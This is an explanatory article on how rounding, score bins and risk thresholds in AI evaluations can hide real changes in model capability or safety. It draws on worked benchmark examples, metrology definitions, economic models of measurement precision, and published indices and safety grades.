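# Coarse scores in AI evaluation: how rounding, binning and thresholds can hide gradual change

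## From a model's performance to a recorded score

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how safely it behaves. Developers run evaluations before they release a model, buyers compare the results, and government institutes run their own tests. In most evaluations of language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, the evaluator gives the model a fixed set of questions or tasks, marks the answers and publishes a summary figure, such as 81% correct. Researchers usually call the set a benchmark and each question or task an item.

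The summary figure usually represents something that varies smoothly. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may manage to repair a given piece of software on seven attempts out of ten. Its success probability on that item, meaning the chance that it completes the task on one attempt, is then 0.7, and in principle this could be any number from 0 to 1. A published result can take far fewer values, such as whole percentages, pass and fail, or three levels of risk. The set of available values is the grid, and the distance between two neighbouring values on a numerical grid is the grid width. A hidden change is a real change in the model that leaves the published value the same.

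### One result from start to finish

Suppose a developer tests three successive versions of a model on a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. Version A solves 403 tasks, version B 406 and version C 409. The example is invented, but a benchmark of this size is realistic. *AI Measurement Science*, a textbook by Truong and Koyejo (2025), lists results for 134 systems on the 500 items of SWE-bench, a benchmark of software tasks.

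Before anyone runs the test, version A has a probability of success on each of the 500 tasks, and the developer wants to know the average. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) makes this assumption explicit by treating each right or wrong answer as a draw from an underlying probability. That probability rises with the sum of two terms: the task's easiness, and the model's ability multiplied by how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones.

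A developer can't directly observe a model's probability of success on a question, only the result of each attempt. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore splits the score on each question into a mean and a random error. If the success probability is 0.7, the mean is 0.7, so a pass (scored 1) has an error of +0.3 and a fail (scored 0) has an error of −0.7.

Evaluators can reduce the randomness in a model's answers by lowering a setting called the temperature. At temperature zero, the model always takes its most probable next word. Miller advises against using this setting to steady a score, because it can make scores coarser. On a true-or-false item with a one-word answer, temperature zero turns every success probability above one half into 1 and every one below it into 0. A model whose probability rises from 0.55 to 0.95 therefore shows no improvement, while one that rises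 from 0.49 to 0.51 goes from certain failure to certain success. Temperature zero can also shift the average score. In one of Miller's worked cases, the success probabilities lie evenly between one third and 1, which gives an expected score of 67%, but at temperature zero the expected score is 75%. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, warns that outputs still vary at temperature zero, for instance because of the way a provider batches requests.

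A person or a program then has to mark the answers. In Inspect, the evaluation software of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a component called a scorer does this and combines the marks into summary figures. A program can check code or a multiple-choice answer. For open-ended answers, evaluators often have a second language model judge them using a written marking guide.

If the model gets several attempts at each item, the evaluator must also decide how to combine them into one mark, and NAAIMES points out that this choice affects what the evaluation measures. Suppose a model has a 0.3 probability of solving a task and makes five independent attempts. Averaging the marks gives an expected score of 0.3. A rule that counts the task as solved if any attempt succeeds, which researchers call pass@5, gives credit about 83% of the time. A rule that requires a majority of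 attempts to succeed gives credit about 16% of the time.

The developer in the example runs each of the 500 tasks once, marks it as a pass or a fail, and divides the number of passes by 500. Version A scores 80.6%, B 81.2% and C 81.8%. These averages already leave out a good deal of detail. For example, they don't show whether three extra passes came from three tasks going from impossible to certain, or from thirty tasks whose probability of success each rose by 0.1.

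The average is also only an estimate. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traces its uncertainty to the model's random choice of words and the benchmark's limited set of problems. The limited set matters when the developer wants to know how well the model performs on similar tasks in general. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, calls this generalized accuracy and separates it from benchmark accuracy, which is performance on these particular 500 tasks. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without differing clearly in generalized accuracy.

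Statisticians express the uncertainty as a standard error, the typical size of the random error in an estimated score. For a score near 81% on 500 tasks, treated as a sample from a larger pool, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points. That is three times the gain from A to B, so one run of each version could not establish that B is the better model. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for comparing models, re-analysed a public ranking and found the same problem in a third of the gaps between neighbouring models, which were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The rest of the example assumes that the gains are real.

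Publication removes more detail. The developer rounds the score to a whole percentage, and its safety policy (much simplified here) sorts models into three risk levels by their score on this benchmark: low below 50%, moderate from 50% and high from 90%. The 90% line is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer's policy or a law calls for stronger safeguards.

| Version | Tasks solved | Score | Rounded score | Risk level |
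|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 403 | 80.6% | 81% | moderate |
| B | 406 | 81.2% | 81% | moderate |
| C | 409 | 81.8% | 82% | moderate |

Rounding hides the gain from A to B but shows the equally large gain from B to C, 0.6 points, as a full point. This difference comes only from rounding. Every count from 403 to 407 rounds to 81%, and A is at the bottom of that range while B is near the top. The risk level does not change at all, because the moderate level covers every count from 250 to 449. A successor to version C could solve forty more tasks and still be rated a moderate risk.

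### Resolution, accuracy and repeatability

Scientists in other fields met these effects long ago and have names for them. In *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) compared the testing of language models to astronomy and microbiology in the early seventeenth century, when the people who used the instruments also built them. They called for a separate discipline of "model metrology", after metrology, the science of measurement. The standard dictionary of metrology is the *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (VIM), which eight international organisations maintain through the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM).

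JCGM's entry *4.14 resolution* defines resolution as the smallest change in the measured quantity "that causes a perceptible change in the corresponding indication", where the indication is whatever the instrument displays. The discrimination threshold, defined in *4.16 discrimination threshold*, is the largest change that leaves the display as it was. The two might be the same for an ideal instrument, but they differ for the rounded scores. A version that solves 407 tasks needs one more to move the display from 81% to 82%, while a version that solves 403 can gain four and stay at 81%. Random variation aside, the smallest change that can show is therefore one task, or 0.2 percentage points, and the largest that can go unseen is four tasks, or 0.8 points. JCGM's notes to both entries allow for this, since they state that resolution and discrimination threshold may depend on the value of the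 quantity and on noise in the instrument.

Accuracy is another matter. AI researchers use the word for the percentage of correct answers. In JCGM's entry *2.13 measurement accuracy* it means how closely a measured value agrees with the true one, and JCGM does not treat it as a number at all. Imagine that the marking program for ten of the 500 tasks has a bug and rejects correct solutions. Any version that solves those ten loses 2 percentage points. Its score is just as fine-grained as before, and a second run will show the same shortfall, but the score is wrong. (For freedom from this kind of systematic error the VIM has a narrower word, trueness, in JCGM's entry *2.14 measurement trueness*.)

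Repeatability describes whether a measurement comes out the same when repeated under fixed conditions (JCGM, *2.21 measurement repeatability*). JCGM's entry *2.20 repeatability condition of measurement* lists those conditions: the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, over a short time. A draft fourth edition of the vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), keeps entries for resolution, discrimination threshold, accuracy and repeatability.

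An evaluation's average score can be stable even when the marks for individual answers are not. For *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual knowledge in the form of lists, an AI judge re-marked the answers of three models five times. Only 86% to 90% of the answers received the same mark every time, yet the averages over 9,045 answers moved by at most 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a slightly less consistent judge, which changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items at temperature zero, but it also reports two identical runs, over only 20 cases, whose accuracy differed by 0.056. The number of items probably explains much of this contrast in stability, since errors on individual items tend to cancel out more in a long test than in a short one.

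Scores that repeat almost perfectly deserve some suspicion. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) had AI judges mark each answer three times, and at first 99.8% of the repeats matched to the last byte. The software that relayed the requests had stored the judges' earlier replies and was sending them back instead of asking the judges again, so the matches did not show that the judges were consistent.

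Readers of a published score also need to know how large a real improvement must be before the evaluation will show it, which none of these definitions covers alone. We can call this the precision floor, the smallest real change that a reader can rely on an evaluation, as run and reported, to register. The closest VIM term is the discrimination threshold, but the precision floor covers the whole chain, from the choice of items to the final rounding. In the example, rounding alone puts the floor at five tasks, or 1 percentage point, because a gain of five tasks always changes the displayed score and a gain of four may not. Random variation raises the floor further.

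Evaluators seldom publish the smallest score difference that their benchmark can distinguish from noise. Anand estimated it for several benchmarks that AI judges mark on a scale from 0 to 5. With the benchmarks' usual numbers of items, it ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points. The median of 60 improvements that Anand collected from published papers was 0.28 points. The panel of judges included a deliberately weak one, which tends to raise the smallest detectable difference, so the estimates may be somewhat too high for a panel an evaluator would choose today. Even so, the gap suggests that much of the progress researchers report on these benchmarks is too small for a single comparison to confirm.

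### Where coarseness enters

Rounding a score for display can hide a gain that is visible in the underlying count, as it did between versions A and B. Scores on a benchmark with few items vary so much by chance that small differences can't be detected reliably, however many decimal places the developer reports. Pass-or-fail scoring gives a model that completes nine steps of a ten-step task the same mark as a model that fails at the outset. If the items are all either very easy or very hard, a model can improve a great deal on moderately difficult tasks while its score hardly changes. A model that fails an average of once in a thousand attempts would get through a 500-attempt safety test without a failure about six times in ten, so a test with no failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. A policy with three risk levels gives the same label to everything between two thresholds.

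How much this coarseness matters depends on who is using the result. A customer who sees 81% for both A and B and picks one at random loses very little. A developer whose stronger safeguards begin at 450 tasks would want to know that a new version had risen from 409 to 445, even though its risk level is still moderate. Every reporting method is coarse to some degree, but the coarseness matters when it hides a change that would have altered somebody's decision.

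## Why quantities are recorded only to a useful precision

In *On the Accuracy of Economic Observations* (1950), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that people trusted official statistics far more than they should. He thought national income figures were probably wrong by 10 to 15 percent, yet governments published them without any estimate of error. *Economic observations* (2013), an essay on the book, repeats his comparison of three official counts of American employment outside farming, which differed by 4 to 18 million people from 1946 to 1961.

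Advisers nevertheless used such figures as if they were exact. According to Econlib, an online library of economics, they often based policy proposals on changes in national income of 1 percent or less, which were well within the margin of error. According to *Observations in a Hostile Environment*, a history of the debate, Morgenstern differed from the social statisticians of his time in taking his standard for handling errors from the natural sciences.

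He also made a point that would hold even for perfect data. Economic statistics, he wrote, pretend to an accuracy that "for the most part is not demanded". Hardly anyone needs national income to the nearest dollar, so a statistician who could count every dollar would still have to decide where to stop. The economic argument for stopping early runs roughly as follows:

Premise 1: Finer measurement costs something.

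Premise 2: A further digit has value only if it could change a decision.

Premise 3: Each further digit is worth less than the one before it, while the cost of adding digits does not fall as fast.

Premise 4: One precision suits everybody who will use the figure.

Conclusion: Recording should stop where the next digit would cost more than it is worth.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption, seldom stated, that one precision suits everybody. The other parts hold up fairly well. Writing down another digit takes almost no effort, but making it meaningful in an AI evaluation may take more test items, more attempts at each item or more careful marking. In *The Economics of Metrology and Measurement*, a report for the British government, Swann (2009) wrote that one benefit of better measurement is fewer mistaken decisions, but advised funders to ask whether further advances would bring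 diminishing returns.

Extra digits can also mislead readers, who assume that a figure is reliable to its last digit (Bailey, 2014). Someone who reads that a light bulb uses 40 watts assumes the true figure is between 39 and 41. A developer that reports a score of 80.6% on 500 tasks therefore invites readers to trust the last digit, although the standard error is about 1.8 points.

### What a further digit is worth

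Decision theorists value a piece of information by how much better a person can expect to do with it than without it. Suppose a company considering buying a model would gain $1,000 for every percentage point by which the model's score exceeds 81%, and lose $1,000 for every point by which it falls short. The seller publishes a rounded score of 84%. The exact score must be between 83.5% and 84.5%, so the company should buy the model whatever the missing digits are, and should pay nothing to learn them.

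A score rounded to 81% could be anywhere from 80.5% to 81.5%. A company that buys knowing only the rounded score breaks even on average. If it knew the exact score, it would buy only in the half of cases where buying is profitable, and would gain an average of $250 in those cases. The missing digits are therefore worth half of $250, or $125, to the company.

Other buyers will have different break-even points. If these are spread evenly along the scale, doubling the grid width doubles the number of buyers whom rounding could lead to the wrong choice. It also doubles the average loss from each wrong choice, because the exact score can be twice as far from the buyer's break-even point. The total loss therefore grows with the square of the grid width.

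### The best grid width

A small model can balance this loss against the cost of measurement. Let w be the grid width. The loss from coarseness is k·w²/12, where w²/12 is the average squared rounding error and k, which represents the stakes, converts squared error into money. Let the cost of recording be c/w, so that halving the grid width doubles the cost. The total is

T(w) = k·w²/12 + c/w.

Widening the grid slightly changes the total at the rate k·w/6 − c/w². When the grid is very fine this rate is negative, so widening saves money, and when the grid is very coarse it is positive. The total is lowest where the rate is zero, which gives w³ = 6c/k, or

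w = (6c/k)^(1/3).

Suppose c is $1,000, k is $6,000, and w is measured in percentage points. The best width is then (6,000/6,000)^(1/3), or 1 point. If the stakes, k, rise eightfold to $48,000, the best width falls to (6,000/48,000)^(1/3), or half a point.

| Grid width (points) | Cost of recording | Loss when k = $6,000 | Total | Loss when k = $48,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $500 | $2,000 | $2,500 | $16,000 | $16,500 |
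| 1 | $1,000 | $500 | **$1,500** | $4,000 | $5,000 |
| 0.5 | $2,000 | $125 | $2,125 | $1,000 | **$3,000** |
| 0.1 | $10,000 | $5 | $10,005 | $40 | $10,040 |

The best width narrows slowly as the stakes rise. The stakes would have to rise a thousandfold to justify one more decimal place, from 1 point to 0.1. Even at the best width, some loss from coarseness remains. This loss is always half the cost of recording, or a third of the two combined, so hidden changes alone do not show that somebody chose the grid badly.

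How slowly the best width shrinks as the stakes rise depends on how the effort of recording is assumed to grow with precision. If each further decimal place takes the same effort, as when a clerk copies out numbers by hand, the best width halves when the stakes rise fourfold. If halving the width takes four times as many test items, the stakes must rise sixteenfold to halve the best width. The cube root is specific to this model, but in all three cases people with more at stake should use a finer grid.

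### Limited attention

Computers can easily store extra digits, but those digits still take up readers' attention. *Discrete Actions in Information-Constrained Decision Problems* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2019) showed that people who limit the attention they give a decision are very likely to choose from a few separate options, even when they would otherwise adjust their choices continuously.

*Discrete Actions in Information-Constrained Tracking Problems*, a working paper by Matějka and Sims (2011), starts from a puzzle about shop prices. In some markets, such as groceries, a price stays fixed for a while, jumps, and later returns to exactly its old value. The cost of changing a price could explain why it stays fixed, but not why it returns to the same few values.

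In their model, a person chooses an action to match a continuously varying target, as a shopkeeper sets a price to suit demand. The person's penalty grows with the distance between the action and the target, and each unit of information about the target used in the choice adds to it. Information is measured as in Claude Shannon's theory of communication, by how much it reduces uncertainty. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit if both answers are equally likely.

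Matějka and Sims proved that if the target stays within a bounded range and the losses vary smoothly enough with the size of the miss, the best plan uses only a finite number of actions. Their proof starts from an equation that every action in the best plan must satisfy. If the plan used a continuous range of actions, the smoothness of the losses would mean that the equation held for every possible action, but it fails for actions far outside the target's range.

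In one numerical example, the target follows a bell curve with the extreme tails cut off, and the best plan uses just three actions. When the penalty for using information is reduced, the best plan uses five, although it needs only about 0.09 bits more information. As in the model of grid width, a smaller penalty leads to finer distinctions.

The result has exceptions. If the target follows a bell curve with infinite tails and losses grow with the square of the error, the best plan uses a continuous range of actions, as long as getting information takes little enough effort. If it takes too much, the person ignores the target and always does the same thing. For targets that usually stay near the centre but occasionally take extreme values, Matějka and Sims found that it makes sense to save attention for the extremes and ignore ordinary small fluctuations. Someone who follows that policy will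 handle a sudden jump well but may miss the early stages of a slow drift.

This result does not justify rounding, because rounding always sends the same exact score to the same whole number, whereas the people in the model choose partly at random, even in identical circumstances. It also depends on Shannon's measure of the cost of information. Hébert and Woodford propose a different measure and report that, unlike Shannon's, it accurately predicts behaviour in perception experiments.

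In *Coarse Grades*, Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) describe how the US Congress asked the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, to consider replacing the exact figures on appliance energy labels with a star rating. The agency reviewed the evidence, ran its own tests and found that consumers learned most from exact figures for expected energy costs. A precise number can help shoppers even if they end up choosing between only two refrigerators.

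### When categories change behaviour

Organisations that already hold an exact score often publish only "pass" or "certified", which the cost of measurement can't explain. Harbaugh and Rasmusen traced this to the need to attract applicants. A mediocre firm may refuse to apply for a certificate that will show it barely passed. If every successful applicant gets the same label, buyers assume the firm is of average quality for the group, so it has more reason to apply.

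Suppose that quality varies evenly from 0 to 1 and that applying for certification costs a firm the equivalent of 0.4. If the certifier publishes exact scores, a firm with a quality of 0.8 nets 0.4 by applying. If it doesn't apply, buyers value it at the average quality of the firms that stay out, which is also 0.4. Only firms above 0.8 therefore apply, and buyers can't tell the others apart. With a pass mark of 0.5, every firm in the upper half applies. The average squared error in buyers' estimates falls from about 0.043 to 0.021, so buyers learn more from the coarser report. A mixed scheme that gives a plain pass to firms between 0.4 and 0.8 and exact scores to those above reduces the error further, to about 0.011.

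These gains depend on the cost of applying. If the cost falls from 0.4 to 0.1, exact scores produce an error of about 0.0007, roughly a thirtieth of the error under the pass mark of 0.5. If certification is compulsory, there is no need to attract applicants. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found some support for this in environmental labels. Of 174 voluntary labels from developed countries, only five gave exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five compulsory labels gave fine or exact grades.

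Coarse grades may also make people work harder. Dubey and Geanakoplos (2010), in *Grading exams*, modelled students who care mainly about their rank in class. If the teacher publishes exact marks, a gifted student who would come top without working gains nothing from effort. But if earning an A takes work, a gifted student who doesn't work shares a B with weaker classmates. When abilities differ widely, the best absolute grading scheme in the model is always coarse and awards fewer As than there are students of the highest ability.

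Whether numerical scores or letter grades are better for students depends on what motivates the students and how the teacher designs the grades. *What is Best for Students, Numerical Scores or Letter Grades?* (2024) identifies realistic conditions under which numerical scores do better than any uniform scheme of letter grades. In its experiments, numerical scores also did better under weaker conditions, though letter grades did better in some cases.

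Accountants face a similar choice between discrete recognition, where an item either meets the criteria for inclusion in a company's accounts or stays out, and continuous measurement, where the accounts record an estimate of its value. Critics complain that discrete recognition suppresses information and encourages companies to design deals around the criteria. Gao and Jiang (2020) modelled both systems in *The economic consequences of discrete recognition and continuous measurement*. In their model, continuous measurement gives investors more information if nobody manipulates the evidence. But it also induces more manipulation, and discrete recognition is more informative when the threat of manipulation is severe. One plausible reason is that any exaggeration can raise a continuous estimate, but it changes a yes-or-no result only if it makes the item meet the criteria.

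*Principles Based versus Rules Based Accounting Standards* notes that recent accounting rules for leases and financial instruments tend to replace yes-or-no recognition with measurement. Leases also show that a category can be useful when it matches a difference that has consequences for the company. Accounting rules had long divided leases into finance leases, which resemble buying on credit, and operating leases, which resemble ordinary rental. In 2016 the international standard-setter dropped this division for companies that rent assets from others, while its American counterpart kept it. Christensen (2023), in *An Evaluation of the Informativeness of the Dual-Classification System for Leases*, compared countries and found that the two classes inform shareholders where bankruptcy and tax law make a similar distinction.

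Sometimes a category is meant to change what firms do. Jiang and Xiong (2025), in *Disclosure Standards for Corporate Social Responsibility*, studied firms that invest in public benefits, such as cleaner production, for the sake of their reputation. A firm earns its rate of return multiplied by what outsiders believe it has invested, and pays half the square of what it actually invests. With full disclosure, a firm with a return of 0.6 invests 0.6 and one with a return of 0.4 invests 0.4. If outsiders learn only whether a firm has invested at least 1, the first firm raises its investment to 1, because its reputation is worth 0.6 and the investment costs 0.5. The second firm would earn only 0.4 for the same cost, so it invests nothing.

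No firm invests more than the line requires, because outsiders would never find out about the extra investment. Jiang and Xiong concluded that a regulator should choose full disclosure if it cares mainly about profits and a well-placed line if it cares mainly about investment. A safety threshold could give AI developers similar incentives.

*Can Information Imprecision Be Valuable?*, by Biswas, Koufopoulos and Thakor, describes a model in which credit rating agencies issue coarse ratings to maximise their own revenue, yet the coarseness may leave society better off. All of these arguments depend on how people react to what an organisation publishes. A certifier may have good reason to publish only "pass", but that is not a reason to delete the exact score from its own files.

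### One figure, many users

Kenessey (1997), in *A Perspective on the Accuracy of Economic Observations*, named "the varying requirements for accuracy" among the problems that Morgenstern's book could still help people to study nearly half a century after it appeared. In the model of grid width, these varying requirements undermine the economic argument. If eight companies use the same published score, each with stakes of $6,000, any one of them paying alone would choose a grid width of 1 point. But a single set of measurements can serve all eight, and the best width for their combined stakes of $48,000 is half a point. An evaluator that considers only one customer will measure too coarsely for the group, whose total cost will be $5,000 instead of $3,000.

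Swann made the same argument about research into measurement, which may cost more than any single user is willing to pay even though the combined benefits to all users would justify the expense. Sellers and buyers may also want different things measured, since sellers would rather not draw attention to areas where their product performs badly.

Users can also need the same score for different purposes. Suppose a developer tests how often its model refuses dangerous requests, and publishes a rounded rate of 98% for five releases in a row. The exact rate could have fallen from 98.4% to 97.6% over those releases, which would mean that the share of dangerous requests the model carries out grew by half, from 1.6% to 2.4%. The rounded rate is precise enough for a customer comparing this model with one that refuses 90% of dangerous requests, but the developer's safety team needs to know whether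 refusals are becoming less reliable, and it can't tell that from the published figures.

The safety team may need finer digits even when the score is inaccurate. If a marking bug wrongly fails the same ten tasks in every release, it doesn't affect the difference between releases. Similarly, statisticians who miss the same tenth of national income every year can still get the growth rate right. Econlib's version of Morgenstern's argument, that no conclusion can follow from small shifts within the margin of error, is therefore too strong for errors that stay the same. It holds better for errors that vary from year to year, and Morgenstern's examples suggest that many do. Even so, dropping every digit smaller than the error in the overall level may hide a trend.

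Calculations can require even more precision. *The Problem of Accuracy of Economic Data*, in Mises Daily, reproduces Morgenstern's example of two equations. If x − y = 1 and x − 1.00001y = 0, then x is 100,001 and y is 100,000. If the coefficient is 0.99999 instead of 1.00001, x is −99,999 and y is −100,000. Rounding the coefficient to four decimal places would make it exactly 1 in both cases, and the equations would have no solution.

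Rounding a score discards digits that nobody can recover later, whereas a precise score can easily be rounded whenever someone wants a whole number. A developer that reports 81% after counting 403 successes in 500 tasks can keep that count with almost no effort. Precise measurement takes a lot of effort, which is a reason to limit how finely people measure but little reason to discard what they have already measured.

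## What rounding and binning remove

Rounding replaces an exact score with the nearest value on a grid. If the exact score is x and the grid width is w, the rounded score is

R(x) = w × ⌊x/w + ½⌋,

where the half-brackets mean "drop the fraction". For whole percentages w is 1, so a score of 80.6 becomes ⌊81.1⌋, or 81. Every exact score from 80.5 up to, but not including, 81.5 gives the same result, and a range like this is a cell. Binning works the same way, except that the cells may differ in width and often have names, such as "moderate", instead of numbers.

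### How a small change shows up

When a model's exact score rises by an amount d smaller than the grid width w, its published score changes only if the exact score started within d of the top of its cell. If the exact score is equally likely to start anywhere in the cell, the probability of this is d/w. With a grid of whole percentages, a gain of 0.3 points therefore has a 30% chance of raising the published score by a full point and a 70% chance of leaving it unchanged. Under the same assumption, the gains of 0.6 points from version A to B and from B to C each had a 60% chance of changing the published score, and only the second did.

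The average published change is w × d/w, which equals d. If a hundred developers each improved a model by 0.3 points, about thirty would announce a gain of one point and about seventy would announce none, so the average would be right. But each developer would publish a wrong figure, either 0.7 points too high or 0.3 too low. Rounding is therefore less of a problem for someone who studies the whole industry than for someone who follows a single model. A gain of 2.3 points would likewise appear as 2 points 70% of the time and as 3 points 30% of the time.

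An exact score's position between rounding boundaries is not always random. If a developer releases a model as soon as its displayed score reaches 90%, the exact score is probably just above 89.5%. A small loss would then almost certainly lower the displayed score to 89%, while a small gain would almost certainly leave it at 90%.

Always rounding down also keeps changes right on average, but it lowers the scores themselves by half a grid width on average. These errors can add up to a large one when each calculation starts from the last rounded result. The Vancouver Stock Exchange started a share index at 1,000 in 1982, recalculated it thousands of times a day and cut off every result after the third decimal place. After 22 months the index stood at about 520, although the market appeared to be rising. Recalculating with ordinary rounding raised it from 524.811 to 1,098.892.

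### The size of the error

If exact scores are spread evenly across a cell, the average squared rounding error is w²/12, the figure used earlier to find the best grid width. The standard deviation of the error is therefore w/√12, or about 0.29w. For scores rounded to whole percentages, that is about 0.29 points, and the error is at most 0.5 points. The error in the difference between two rounded scores is larger, with a standard deviation of about 0.41w, and can reach almost a full grid width.

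Rounding error is often small compared with the other errors in a single score. On the 500-task benchmark, random variation alone gives a standard error of about 1.75 points, and rounding to whole percentages raises it only to about 1.78.

Rounding also changes the apparent spread of a set of scores, which is usually measured by the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the exact scores follow a smooth curve that covers several cells and tails off at both ends, the rounding error is almost unrelated to the exact score. Their variances then add, so the rounded scores have a variance about w²/12 larger than the exact ones. The statistician W. F. Sheppard worked out how to undo this in the 1890s. For the variance, Sheppard's correction subtracts w²/12. If whole-number ratings have a variance of 0.75, for example, the corrected variance is about 0.67.

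Sheppard's correction works well even on coarse grids. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half the grid width, the corrected variance is within about 3% of the true value. The correction fails when all the scores round to the same value. Five releases that all display 98% have a rounded variance of zero, and the correction turns this into −0.083, but a variance can't be negative.

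The correction also fails when scores stop abruptly instead of tailing off. Exact scores spread evenly from 79.5 to 82.5 have a variance of 0.75, but rounding them gives equal numbers of 80s, 81s and 82s, with a variance of 0.67. The rounded variance is already too small, and the correction makes the error worse by subtracting another 0.083. The correction is also unsuitable for ratings that pile up at the top of a five-point scale.

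### Why noise before rounding can help

If software reports only whole percentages and a model's exact score is 81.3 on every run, the software will report 81 however often the evaluator repeats the test. If the exact score instead varies between runs, following a bell curve with a mean of 81.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, about 5% of runs will show 80, 60% will show 81, 34% will show 82 and 1% will show 83. The average of many such runs is 81.298, almost exactly the true mean. If the model's mean score improves to 81.4, the average also rises to about 81.4, although each run still shows only a whole number.

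The noise works because it spreads the exact scores across several cells, and the share of scores in each cell depends on where the centre lies. Engineers call noise that they add for this purpose dither. For bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ, the largest possible bias in the average is close to (w/π) × exp(−2π²σ²/w²), once σ is at least a quarter of the grid width. It falls very quickly as the noise grows:

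| Standard deviation of the noise | Largest bias after many readings |
|---|---|
| none | 0.5w |
| 0.1w | 0.29w |
| 0.25w | 0.09w |
| 0.5w | 0.002w |

If w is the rounding step and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5w, rounding raises the variance of each reading from 0.25w² to about 0.33w². The evaluator then needs about 133 runs with rounded readings to match the precision of 100 runs with exact ones.

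Noise doesn't help when the evaluator rounds after averaging. If the evaluator averages a hundred unrounded scores and rounds the result once, the average will be very close to 81.3 and the published figure will be 81. If the model improves to 81.4, the published figure will still be 81, and extra runs only make that more certain. To benefit from repeated runs, readers need either the individual results or an average with more digits.

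When a language model chooses its words at random, its pass rate over repeated attempts can show small changes in its success probability, even though each attempt is marked only pass or fail. The randomness acts as natural dither, which is noise that lets an average recover detail lost to rounding. Setting the temperature to zero removes this randomness and can therefore hide those changes.

### Whole-number indices

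Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines nine evaluations into an Intelligence Index and usually reports it in whole numbers. When the company launched version 5 of the index in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports a score of 65 for that model, which was released in November, and a median of 40 for comparable models.

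Rounding to whole numbers hardly affects a comparison between scores of 65 and 40. But the unrounded gap between scores of 58 and 57 could be anything from just above 0 to just below 2 points. Even two models with the same score could be almost a full point apart. For example, Artificial Analysis gave both Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra a score of 53 in September.

The company has estimated a 95% confidence interval of less than ±1% for its index, based on more than ten repeats of the tests on certain models. If this means one point on the index, the standard deviation from run to run is at most about 0.5, or half the grid width. With that much noise, readers could recover the missing digits from many separately rounded runs, but they see only one published score per model. Run-to-run noise and rounding together could give the difference between two published scores a standard error of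 about 0.8 points. In July 2026 Artificial Analysis described scores of 61 and 60 as "effectively tied", which seems right.

The weights in the index can hide far more than the rounding does. Artificial Analysis's methodology gives a 5% weight to avoiding hallucination, which means giving a false answer instead of declining to answer. If a model's hallucination rate rose from 20% to 39%, the index would fall by only 0.95 points, and a small gain in coding could cancel that out. AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, has a 15% weight and uses Elo ratings, which are based on comparisons between pairs of answers. One index point corresponds to 133 Elo points on this test, and a model with that lead would win about 68% of comparisons under the usual Elo formula. An extra decimal place in the index would not show which of these abilities had changed.

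Scores are also hard to compare over time because the index itself changes. In August, Artificial Analysis replaced the AI models that mark several tests and updated one of the tests. Most scores moved by less than a point, though one rose by 2.7. Claude Opus 5 scored 61 in July, 63 in August and, after further changes to the tests, 51 in September. Rounding can explain less than one point of either change. Artificial Analysis now also publishes a Progress Index, which tracks models over time on one continuous scale.

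### Letter grades for safety

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on their safety practices. A panel of seven experts gave letter grades in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, though not every expert graded every area. The institute converted the letters to numbers on the American scale, where a C is 2.0 and a C+ is 2.3. It then averaged the numbers within each area, averaged the six area scores, and converted the overall score back into a letter.

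The published scores and letters fit a rule of rounding down, so that a company gets a C+ only if it scores at least 2.3. Rounding to the nearest letter would have changed six of the nine grades:

| Company | Score | Published grade | Nearest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D |
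| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D− |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Rounding down is a reasonable convention, since a grade often certifies that somebody has reached a standard. But it changed the headline result, because the institute reported that three companies had failed, and only Mistral would have failed under the other rule.

OpenAI's grade fell from C+ in the previous edition to C. A C+ covers scores from 2.3 up to 2.7, so the letters show only that its score fell by between 0.02 and 0.42 points. Google DeepMind kept its C, but its score could have fallen by as much as 0.28 points without changing the letter. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points. Even if all seven experts had graded all six areas, raising three or four of the 42 grades by one step would probably have closed that gap.

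Averaging the experts' grades recovers some detail. One expert may give a company a C and another a C+, and their average lies between the two. Disagreement between the experts acts as dither here, but it also reflects real differences in what they value, so the average is best read as a summary of the panel's opinion. Converting the average back to a letter discards the detail again. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported a C+ for Anthropic and a C each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The letters alone make OpenAI and Google DeepMind look tied, although their scores differ by 0.27, almost a whole step.

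### AI judges' rating scales

An AI judge that rates answers from 1 to 5 in whole numbers rounds each rating separately. If every answer improved by 0.28 points, the median gain in Anand's collection of published improvements, about 28% of the ratings would rise by a full point and the rest would stay the same, so the average over hundreds of answers of varying quality would still rise by about 0.28.

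This does not work if the answers are too similar. Suppose the judge's unrounded ratings average 4.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Almost every answer gets a 4, and the average rating is 4.00. If every answer then improves by 0.1, the average rises only to 4.02, so four-fifths of the improvement is lost. A pass-or-fail judge has only one boundary, so its scores don't record any change that does not cross it. For one set of checks in AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis tells its judges to award no partial credit.

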